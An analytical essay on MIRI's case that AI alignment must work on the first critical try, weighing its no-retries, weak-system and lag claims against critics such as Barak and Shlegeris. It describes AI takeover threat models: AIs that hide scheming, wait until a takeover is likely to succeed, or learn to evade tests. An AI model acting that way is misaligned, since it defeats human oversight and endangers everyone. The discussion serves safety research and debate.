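# Alignment as a one-shot problem in MIRI's case for pessimism

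## MIRI, its main texts and the three claims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that expects artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone on Earth if companies keep developing it as they do now. MIRI distinguishes an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its alignment, meaning whether it pursues goals its makers would endorse. It thinks companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, before anyone knows how to align it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but MIRI argues that nobody would survive a failure to align superintelligence, so alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. This makes it hard to say what evidence, short of the catastrophe, would count for or against the argument.

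Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the plan rested on an assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the matter and decided he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2006 to 2012 it built communities around the subject. It took its present name in 2013, while working on mathematical foundations, and started a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this push had "largely failed". Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication first because, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had grown more pessimistic that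 humanity would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. MIRI (2025) noted in a fundraising appeal that it still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research, but it now publicly demands that all AI development stop until someone has solved alignment.

### The texts

Yudkowsky posted the oldest of the three main texts, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He wrote for people who already knew the basic arguments. In the preamble, he calls the text a "poorly organized list of individual rants" that he published because the alternative was publishing nothing. MIRI keeps a copy on its site with a new introduction for readers who lack the background.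 The items on retries and on weak systems are almost word for word the same in both versions.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is calmer and more orderly. MIRI published it on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, as an introduction for readers who need to catch up. It also describes the policy steps that MIRI thinks could avert the catastrophe, and reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response soon.

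Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on September 16, 2025. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes three parts: the case that AI is dangerous, a story about how a disaster might unfold, and a discussion of what to do. The book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, everyone everywhere dies. MIRI also put a draft treaty on the book's website. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. The online supplement published with the book fills that role, so it may answer objections that the book does not.

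*AGI Ruin* is one man's list, *The Problem* is an institutional statement, and the book has two authors, who wrote it for people with no interest in forum debates. Not everyone at MIRI agrees, either. The January 2024 update includes a dissenting note from a contributor who thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The update also reports that colleagues have different levels of hope about alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence first. "MIRI's view" is shorthand for the many points on which Yudkowsky, Soares and the institute's official publications agree.

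### The three claims

Three claims recur in these texts. The no-retries claim is that once an AI could kill everyone, nobody can learn from an alignment failure, so alignment must already work. The weak-system claim is that any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment is too weak to stop others from building a lethal one. The lag claim is that alignment carries over to new conditions far less well than capabilities do, and that alignment research is far behind capabilities research.

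The original pessimistic conclusion needs all of them. If people could retry, they could find a working method by trial and error. If a weak and harmless system could end the danger, nobody would have to run a dangerous one. And if alignment were keeping pace with capabilities, a single attempt might well succeed. (MIRI's later preference for an international ban over a decisive use of AI changes what the weak-system claim is needed for, though MIRI has not withdrawn it.)

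The no-retries claim has changed least. Yudkowsky calls the first time anyone operates an AI at a level where misalignment is fatal the "first critical try", and *The Problem* uses the same phrase three years later. Soares was still making the point in the summer of 2026. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, he said that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once AIs could succeed, he said, there is no second chance to learn from the error in the way science usually does.

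### What the 2022 preamble concedes

The preamble to *AGI Ruin* is the best evidence that this claim is the central one, because in it Yudkowsky concedes almost everything else.

He sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety, an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He adds that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certain extinction, and that a team which managed that could probably push it under 5% with only slightly more effort. This answers the common complaint that MIRI calls the problem hopeless only because it demands perfection. It also makes the claim bolder, since it is much harder to show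 that people will miss a low bar than a high one. But the AI has to be powerful enough to do the enormous task. A harmless system that changes nothing does not count as a success, so the definition of success already relies on the weak-system claim.

He then says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that human science could overcome every difficulty on it given 100 years and unlimited retries. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that turned out to work. With that book, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

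He adds an example for readers who know machine learning. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units, and each unit applies a fixed function to its input. For the first decades of the field, most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is at most 1/4. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by that slope. After ten layers, the sigmoids alone have cut the signal by a factor of at least 4^10, about a million, so the early layers barely learn. The replacement, ReLU, is max(x, 0), which has a slope of 1 for any positive input and so doesn't shrink the signal. Anyone who has heard of ReLU can write it down in a few seconds, but the field took decades to discover and validate it, and the networks that trained badly in the meantime did no great harm.

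So the textbook is a list of the answers that failed attempts would have bought. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people will go into the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids, because they cannot afford the failures that would have taught them better. (The comparison does assume that simple, robust answers exist to be found. He offers no argument for that in the preamble, and it sits a little oddly beside a later item on the list, where he denies that alignment has a simple core of the kind general intelligence has. The two are compatible if a method can be simple for engineers to apply without its result being something training would stumble on by itself.)

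In the third item on the list, Yudkowsky says that the need to succeed on the first critical try is where "practically all of the real lethality comes from". But the preamble imagines removing two constraints together, the lack of retries and the lack of time, and in the fourth item he writes that either alone would be a terrifying challenge. Time is limited because of competition; he estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Unlimited retries would not save humanity if it had only a few months to use them. Still, he puts more weight on the lack of retries, and most of his case would no longer hold if people could safely fail with AI at full power and had time to try again.

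The concession also matters because Yudkowsky's claim is, on its face, one that evidence should be able to strengthen or weaken. He claims that humanity is not on course to achieve alignment in practice, in time, under present conditions, which people can observe and which can change. A claim that alignment is impossible in principle would call for a proof instead.

### Hard cores and protective belts

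MIRI has kept all three claims through many new observations since 2022. Whether that counts against it depends on how a reasonable person should respond to evidence that doesn't fit their theory. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a useful account of this around 1970. He observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails. They work within what he called a research programme, which has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observation and theory disagree.

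In Newtonian astronomy, for example, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path these laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the place Le Verrier had indicated. Astronomers had saved the hard core by changing the number of planets, which belonged to the protective belt.

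Some years later Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off. He proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravitation, which replaced the hard core itself.

Le Verrier's reasoning was no worse the second time. Lakatos concluded that protecting a programme's core is normal and often wise, and that the protection should be judged by what it yields over a run of cases. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead it to predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, as with Neptune. He called it degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate facts already known. He set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, and his friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without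 one the rule forbids nothing. This weakness is more serious for MIRI's subject than for astronomy, because the main prediction is an event after which nobody will be left to check it. A programme of this kind therefore has to be judged on lesser predictions that can be checked beforehand.

### Three ways a claim can be fixed

Lakatos's hard core is the set of claims that researchers decide not to give up. A claim can also go unchanged for other reasons, and it would be unfair to call every unchanged claim dogmatic.

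The claim that alignment is a one-shot problem may be true by definition. If a critical try is one where misalignment kills everyone, nobody can learn from a failed one, because a failure that people survived would not have been critical. Yudkowsky can therefore hold the claim whatever the evidence. But to draw conclusions about the world from it, he has to add that AI development will contain such a moment and that what people learn before it will not be enough, neither of which is true by definition.

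The weak-system claim may instead follow from other claims, such as premises about how many developers there are and how much power it would take to stop them all. If so, evidence against it has to be evidence against those premises, and a person who gives up a premise should be ready to give up the claim. Similarly, a physicist can reasonably decline to inspect a perpetual-motion machine because the conservation of energy rules it out, and anyone who wants to change her mind should challenge that law.

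Or its holders may be discounting contrary evidence, either by explaining away results they would have welcomed had they gone the other way or by narrowing the claim afterwards. Of these possibilities, only this one is a fault, and it is difficult to establish because from outside it can look just like a definition or a deduction. It helps to check what the holders said before the result came in and to ask how they would have treated the opposite result. If someone argues that good behaviour in a weak AI shows nothing because the system is too weak for its behaviour to matter, then bad behaviour in an equally weak AI should not show much either, unless they can give a reason for treating the two differently. There may be such a reason, just as one leak proves a boat unsound although a dry hour in harbour does not prove it fit for the ocean. But the reason has to be stated, and it has to apply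 to results nobody has seen yet.

MIRI accepts a standard of this sort, at least in its writing. In its January 2024 update, it wrote that it does not want its identity tied to its old views and that it should drop any that prove mistaken. It has dropped at least one, the belief it was founded on, although Yudkowsky gave that up by thinking it through, not because of an experiment. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument as premises and a conclusion, Bensinger (2023) replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people's actual reason for expecting ruin is a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence. Someone who holds the view for that reason cannot also decide, as the Newtonians did with the laws of motion, that no evidence will count against it, because if many observations raised the probability, others could lower it.

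## The argument that alignment must work on the first dangerous try

In the third item of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives examples of AIs dangerous enough that running one would be the first critical try. Most involve nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that he thinks a clever enough AI could design to spread around the world and kill. An AI with that ability is dangerous if its operators let it build a nanosystem, or if it can get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. He also lists an AI that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them.

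In the same item, Yudkowsky accepts that before the first dangerous try people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems that won't kill anyone when they fail. The difficulty, which he takes up in the tenth item, comes from how developers train AI. They run the system, score what it does with a number called the loss, and adjust it to lower the loss. To train lethal behaviour out of an AI this way, they would have to let it behave lethally first. So they have to train it while it is passively safe, meaning too weak to do serious damage whatever its goals, and hope that what it learned still holds once it is strong. This is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which they use it, and Yudkowsky expects it to be very large.

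He gives his reasons in items 12 to 15 of the list on MIRI's site. A more intelligent AI has more options, both in what it can do to the world and in how it can think, so a fault that developers patched in a weak system may come back in a strong one. Other faults may not appear in weak systems at all, and his example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing about the order in which the alignment problems of superintelligence appear, and we guess that deception is somewhere in the middle, then about half of them will first appear after deception does. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, provoke it in the right form and find a solution that still works later.

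The figure of one half only restates the guess that deception appears in the middle of the sequence of problems. It also doesn't tell us when the later half will appear. If deception appears in systems that are still far too weak to hurt anyone, the problems that come after it may also have years to appear harmlessly. The argument is much stronger if deception appears late.

One problem seems bound to appear late, because an AI can't weigh a real chance to kill its programmers and escape until it has one. A clever AI would take that chance only when it was confident of winning and saw little to gain from waiting longer. Developers can stage a similar chance for a weak system and train against what they see, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence. In item 15 he adds that fast capability gains "seem likely" and could cause many of the things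 alignment relies on to fail at about the same time. He points to human evolution as an example. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and people departed from that aim late and suddenly, when contraception arrived amid a burst of other new technology.

### Before and After

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. They call the gap between the two periods the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence.

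The online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 10*, which accompany the chapter "A Cursed Problem", define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. A page called "A Closer Look at Before and After" explains why testing can't establish that anyone has succeeded.

The page gives the example of someone who is thinking of making their co-worker Bob the dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of their town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching him, and they could still beat him up and refuse him the job. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Bob's good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with that option, because he didn't have it there.

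Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a good enough theory of how the AI thinks could solve this problem. With such a theory, developers could read the AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, or build a simulation that puts it in the same state of mind as a real opportunity would. But the developers' confidence would then rest on a theory that nobody could check against the real case until it happened. The AI's mind would probably also change a good deal on the way to superintelligence, and it might build successors that work differently inside, so the developers would need an untested theory of those changes as well.

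The supplement compares the alignment problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can't physically reach a probe to repair it after launch, and as Steven Adler (2025) observed in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere of Mars. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) discusses two cases. One was Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it would have entered orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry extremely well, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in zero gravity.

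The other case is Viking 1, which NASA designed to accept new software by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another correction. Yudkowsky draws the lesson that a mechanism for fixing errors can itself break.

Both cases show that careful people can fail on a first attempt and that tests can miss the one condition that matters, but they don't show how often this happens. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, complained in the autumn of 2025 that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. He has a point, since Viking 1 had been operating on Mars for six years before the bad update. Yudkowsky's better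 argument is that NASA understood its probes far more thoroughly than anyone understands the inside of an AI, but this concerns the state of alignment research rather than first attempts in general.

### Where the pessimism comes from

The argument has three steps: (i) above some level of capability, a failure of alignment is fatal; (ii) no test below that level gives an AI a real option to take over; and (iii) alignment achieved below that level will probably not carry over to systems above it. In disputes about "one try", one side is often defending one of these steps while the other is attacking a different one.

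A fatal level exists almost by definition, provided that AI gets that far. Barak and MIRI agree on this, though not on how sharply the level is defined. Barak accepts that once AI systems are deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure, they could do almost any amount of damage if they all turned malicious together, quite possibly up to extinction. But he doubts that "taking over" has a precise meaning, and asks whether it would be enough to take over the United States, North Korea, or a single company that then grew.

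The definition needs to be clear about which failures it covers. An AI that cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically in new situations is misaligned, but it may not want power. One reader of *Irretrievability* suggested that the crux is how likely an alignment failure is to produce a schemer, meaning an AI that pretends to be aligned while working towards its own goals. Yudkowsky could answer that only fatal failures count, but then he can't use every sign of poor alignment as evidence that a fatal failure is coming.

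Even if failure becomes fatal at some level of AI capability, that doesn't determine how likely failure is either. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist who defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spot late. Humanity gets one shot at deflecting it because the impact would be global, lethal and irreversible, however much earlier spaceflight has taught us. That seems right, and it also means that people can be well prepared for a one-shot problem. Yudkowsky also uses wars as examples, and describes how France spent years fortifying the Maginot Line, then fell in 1940 because German forces came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. A reader pointed out that the Germans also had only one shot, and their plan worked.

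The same readers discussed genetically engineered humans, who might be both very clever and psychopathic and might wipe out everyone else. One reader thought this could also be a one-shot problem, though a much easier one than AI. If "one shot" covers both a late asteroid and engineered children, it can't by itself justify a probability of extinction above 90%.

### What a test can and can't reproduce

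The claim about testing largely follows from the definition. If a test gave the AI a real option to take over, the AI would already be above the fatal level and the test would be the critical try. The only gap is that an AI acts on what it believes, so developers might be able to test it by deceiving it into thinking it could take over.

Someone arguing with Barak illustrated this with numbers, building on a remark by the researcher Nina Panickssery that an AI could be more or less likely to succeed. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make its attempt when it estimates that the chance has reached 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days, then attempts a takeover on day 23. Its capability has grown smoothly, but its behaviour has changed all at once, and nothing developers saw on day 22 would have warned them.

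Now suppose the developers run tests that trick the AI into overestimating its chance of success by five percentage points. On day 18 it believes its chance is 23%, when it is really 18%, and it makes its attempt. There is an 82% chance that it fails and the developers have something to study. That is better than waiting for day 23, but the developers take a large risk to learn this way. If each round of retraining only teaches the AI to wait until its chance is one point higher, the developers will face attempts at 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%. The chance of surviving all five is 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.78, or about one in three.

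The example understates the developers' problem, because an AI that gambles on a 23% chance of success is reckless. Even if nobody deceived it, it would fail more than three times in four, and people would get a warning shot, meaning a serious failure that they survive and could learn from. An AI that waits until it believes its chance is 95% is much more dangerous. If developers inflated its estimate by five points, it would act when its real chance was 90%. To see what it does at a believed 95% while running a real risk of only 5%, they would have to inflate its estimate by ninety points. That would require a nearly perfect illusion, and the AI may be better at spotting illusions than they are at making them. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that laboratory tests depend on an untested theory of how the AI thinks.

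Barak objected to the example because it treats AI as a single agent concerned only with takeover. If many copies from several companies are running, some will probably slip up and get caught, even if each one calculates correctly. Catching one would help a good deal, provided the people who catch it can tell what it was doing.

### The objection from gradual progress

So most of the pessimism has to come from the forecast that alignment won't carry over. Soon after the 2022 list came out, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often slid between claiming that alignment must work on the first critical try and claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Readers of *Irretrievability* quote this passage. Sam Marks added that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers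 some chances to practise.

Yudkowsky denies the stronger claim that nothing carries over from earlier attempts. He writes that Mars Observer would have failed sooner if NASA had learned nothing from previous probes, but that NASA hadn't learned enough. This position is coherent, but it turns the dispute into one about quantities. As one reader said, the two sides disagree about how much carries over, and the historical cases can't settle that for AI. Yudkowsky estimates that the jump from laboratory AI to a superintelligence with real power is far larger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and he calls the opposite view incredibly stupid. He may be right about the size of the jump, but this is an estimate, and he doesn't derive it from the fact that the try is critical.

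Barak, by contrast, expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each in wide use before the next one arrives. Developers would repeatedly have to go from solving the first *n* problems to solving problem *n* + 1, rather than leap from a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe to a machine that can conquer the world. His version of the story about Bob has many Bobs, who start as interns, become junior and then senior workers, manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone offers them a country. None of these Bobs would have done anything else perfectly, yet MIRI's story requires every one of them to hide its intentions perfectly at every stage.

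He thinks it much more likely that badly aligned systems would cause harm that grows from one generation to the next, in public. If humanity fails, in his view, it will have had many chances and missed them all. He says that people are quite capable of this, and that current alignment methods won't be good enough for stronger systems. But he doesn't believe that a method could work one day and fail completely after a sixteen-hour training run, as he takes the book's disaster story to require. He also thinks the book exaggerates how little control people have over systems they don't fully understand. Microsoft Windows contains tens of millions of lines of code accumulated over decades, and people still find serious security holes in it, yet they use it and shape it.

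*Continuity Assumptions* describes the systems this view predicts, including AIs that are slightly superhuman in some field but still bad at planning to kill everyone, and AIs that have begun to deceive people but do it badly. If such systems exist for long enough, developers can make many of their mistakes on these systems. According to Lawfare, a national-security publication, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

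Yudkowsky answers that a continuous move from Before to After still requires generalising from one to the other. In 2025, when Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised a similar objection to *The Problem*, Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. Suppose you are raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to defeat your army and burn your city down. Everything you know about handling it comes from when it was small. That knowledge has to work on the grown dragon the first time, whether it takes a day to grow up or ten years. If there are a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at different speeds, people still have to apply what they learned from dragons that couldn't kill them to dragons that can.

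Shlegeris agreed that the two situations are different and that some risk is unavoidable. But Yudkowsky was claiming that the lessons would *probably* fail, and Shlegeris didn't see how the dragon example showed that. He remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two settings matters only if the machine depends on what differs.

I think Shlegeris wins this exchange on logic. The dragon story shows that people have to generalise, which he had already granted, and it is persuasive because readers expect grown dragons to behave differently from young ones. The machine example doesn't settle the matter either, because a machine has no interest in waiting until it reaches Australia. An AI that wants power has a reason to behave differently once it can win, and the move from Before to After changes exactly that reason. The value of the machine example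 depends on whether AIs will want power.

Shlegeris also distinguished the capability level at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. He saw no strong reason why the two should be close together. Many individual humans are clever enough to plot, but none of them can overpower humanity. If AIs start plotting while they are still weak, developers can catch them, try out remedies and see which ones work. If they don't start until long after they have overtaken people at everything, people can use very capable AIs that are still on their side to work on alignment. People get neither advantage only if AIs reach the two levels at nearly the same time.

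Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, described a nasty intermediate case in reply to Barak. Suppose that every scheming AI above a certain level of capability can hide reliably, that the schemers are patient because they count a later AI's takeover as a win, and that takeover becomes possible only at a higher level. Developers can then study only schemers that are bad at hiding, but their methods have to work on ones that are good at it. The schemers just below the level where hiding becomes reliable are the most informative and also the hardest to catch. When a remedy seems to work on one of them, developers can't easily tell whether it stopped the scheming or taught the AI to hide it better. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not implausible, and he still expects that people can study scheming beforehand to some extent.

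A co-author of a paper on scheming that Barak had cited had the same worry. AIs are getting better at recognising tests, and developers have commercial reasons to train away whatever misbehaviour they notice. The observed rate of misbehaviour may therefore fall to zero and look like progress while the underlying problem remains. This is the most serious difficulty for "many shots", because people can learn from an attempt only if they can see its result. Experiments can provide evidence about this by testing whether training against visible misbehaviour also removes the hidden kind.

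### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

The speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, has long been part of MIRI's case. The extreme version is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up AI research, which produces better AIs that speed it up further. In *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier (2025) wrote that the rest of their argument depends on this idea and criticised them for barely defending it. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will have more than one try.

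Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the core argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He notes that the AI in the book's disaster story can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost control. He says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way on purpose, to show that their argument doesn't need an explosion. Yudkowsky takes the same position in 2026. He lists rapidity as a difficulty separate from the lack of retries, and complains that people take "one shot" to mean that a superintelligence would win instantly.

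He hasn't simply retreated under pressure. The item on the first critical try in the 2022 list doesn't mention speed, and the remark about fast gains comes twelve items later, qualified with "likely". The speed of progress doesn't affect whether a fatal level exists, and a fully realistic safe test is impossible at any speed.

The possibility of slow gains should weaken the forecast that alignment won't carry over. Yudkowsky expected many problems to arrive together, before anyone could deal with them one at a time, because he expected fast gains. Unless he has found another reason, he ought to be somewhat less confident. Someone else in the discussion of *The Problem* estimated that three years with AIs near the human level would make a takeover look about three times less likely. That number is a guess, but the direction seems hard to dispute, and Harms himself agrees that a long, slow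 period of working with weaker AIs would help. He also admits that it is hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble current models. This makes him more worried, but if he doesn't know how large the shift will be, he can't use its size to show that failure is nearly certain.

Yudkowsky's own example also depends on speed more than he allows. He is right that France had no time to watch the first German battalion come out of the forest, learn from it, and rebuild the Maginot Line before the second one appeared, because the fortifications took years and the attack took days. French commanders had expected the Ardennes to delay an attack for at least three days and probably a week, which they thought gave them time to bring up troops. If the Germans had needed a year, France would have had time to respond. As one reader noticed, the outcome depends on how long people need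 to prepare a defence compared with how long the threat takes to develop.

Continuous progress can still be too fast by that measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, told Barak in 2025 that he also expects fairly continuous progress. But he expected it to be so fast that no AI would take over its company's datacentre, misbehave further and then get caught before another AI succeeded permanently. He wrote that if he expected several such incidents, he would also expect several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength. He said this before the incidents of 2026, so they can count as evidence for or against his prediction.

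### One try, or only one loss

Succeeding on the "first critical try" usually wouldn't end the danger, though the phrase suggests it would. If developers align one superintelligence, they or their competitors will want to build a better one the next year, and the method that worked on the old one has to work on the new one. A commenter on Barak's remarks compared this to a repeated game that people can win any number of times but that ends the first time they lose.

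Suppose ten generations of dangerous AI must each be aligned, and each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the earlier ones went. The chance of surviving all ten is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of aligning each generation | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

A method that works nine times in ten would be a great success by the low standard of the 2022 preamble, but using it ten times would probably kill everyone.

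But developers would also learn from each success, because they would be working with AIs that could take over and didn't, which is evidence nobody can have before the first critical try. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 81%, and further generations hardly reduce it. If the chance of failure falls more slowly, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original 10%, and so on, the chance of surviving ten generations is still 74%. But that chance falls towards zero as the generations continue, because the risks add up without limit. One reader of *Irretrievability* made this point, saying that the risk must shrink faster than one over the number of tries.

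The results may also depend on one another. If every generation relies on the same idea, and it works for all of them or none, then a 90% chance of success with the first is a 90% chance overall, and "one try" is accurate. Barak's gradual series of models looks most hopeful if what people learn from one generation mostly applies to the next. If some generations bring new problems, each of those generations is a new try with everything at stake.

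Yudkowsky's original plan would have avoided the later generations. People would use the first aligned AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a lethal AI.

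## The argument that no safe, weak AI system can end the danger

An AI able to carry out a pivotal act could probably also kill everyone, so people would have to align it first. Using an AI too weak to hurt anybody would be far safer, but Yudkowsky argues in items 4 to 7, 9, 11 and 30 of the list on MIRI's site that no AI that weak could carry out a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky first argues that the leading developer can't end the danger by holding back, because others will soon be able to build a lethal AI. The graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train AI are all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. As time passes, rivals will need a smaller share of the world's computing power to build such a system. Building something harmless instead wouldn't stop them. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also very passively safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook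 AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

So somebody has to stop the rivals, who would resist and are roughly as capable as the people trying to stop them. If those people could do it unaided, they could do it today. They can't, so they need an AI that can work out what they couldn't. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI would be able to kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and that only its design would keep it from doing so. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

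Practice on safe tasks wouldn't solve this problem, in his view. Developers couldn't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and they wouldn't get a thousand attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to do something far from anything in its training and stay aligned while doing it. People couldn't check its plan before it acted, either. A plan they couldn't have made themselves relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything it would do. He says that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, that AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

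### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", using nanomachines that would hunt them down. He says he doesn't advocate it. The machines would have to operate in an enormously complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people treat as respectable politics. When somebody is shocked, he can truthfully answer that he wouldn't do it, and that it is only a "mild overestimate" of the power the job requires. (He admits that if it weren't an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and he couldn't disown it.)

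He uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He usually finds that the system is either too weak to do it or no longer easy to align. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the target as a system powerful enough to make a difference but not so powerful that nobody can align it.

The example, though, shows how much power a small group would need to stop everyone else against their will. The Chinese government can send the police to close a data centre in Shanghai without needing nanomachines. The power required depends on who wants development stopped, and Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that half a dozen developers refuse to stop and that no authority is willing to make them.

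### What would count as a counterexample

A single counterexample would refute the weak-system claim. It would have to be an AI that is passively safe, is strong enough to stop every rival, and does something people can't already do without it. If people could already do it, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. Yudkowsky says that people have failed to find an example because none exists, and that there is no reason one should.

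Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs more ability to stop all the rivals than a misaligned AI needs to be lethal. But an AI isn't lethal just because it can do what people can't. AlphaFold 2, which he mentions elsewhere in the list, predicts the shapes of proteins and threatens nobody. He therefore needs the further premise that stopping the rivals takes broad ability of a kind that could also defeat humanity. That seems right for a lab acting alone against resistance, but it is less obvious for narrower jobs.

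Many people's favourite candidate is an AI that helps to solve alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) expects AIs to generate ideas, spot problems in them and suggest changes well before any AI is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, since AIs may not solve it if people can't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" that an AI able to solve the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", a claim that *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes and disputes.

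Whether people would have to trust an AI that helps with alignment research depends on how much of its work they could check. Christiano says that in virtually every field of research it is much easier to verify an answer than to come up with one. Mathematicians can check proofs they would never have found, but everything that makes a proof valid is on the page. The answer people want here is a method for aligning an AI that could take over. They could check the mathematics and ordinary experiments behind the method, but they could not safely test it on such an AI. How much useful work AI helpers can do short of that test is partly an empirical question, and the 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers is relevant to it.

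A sound method wouldn't stop a rival who ignored it, either. If it took little extra effort, rivals would have every reason to adopt it, because without it they would die too. If it slowed them down by two years, someone would have to force them to use it, and the original problem would return.

AI could also help to verify limits on chips, for example by searching satellite photographs for undeclared data centres. Such software is passively safe, but it only finds violations, and states would have to act on them. It probably fails the third condition too, because states could do much of the verification with inspectors and registers. In 2022 one reader worried that any system complicated enough to detect rogue AIs would be complicated enough for a superhuman AI to hack. This is a serious problem for a system that has to catch superhuman AIs, but it matters less for one that keeps people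 from building them, since as long as it works it only has to withstand humans and weaker machines.

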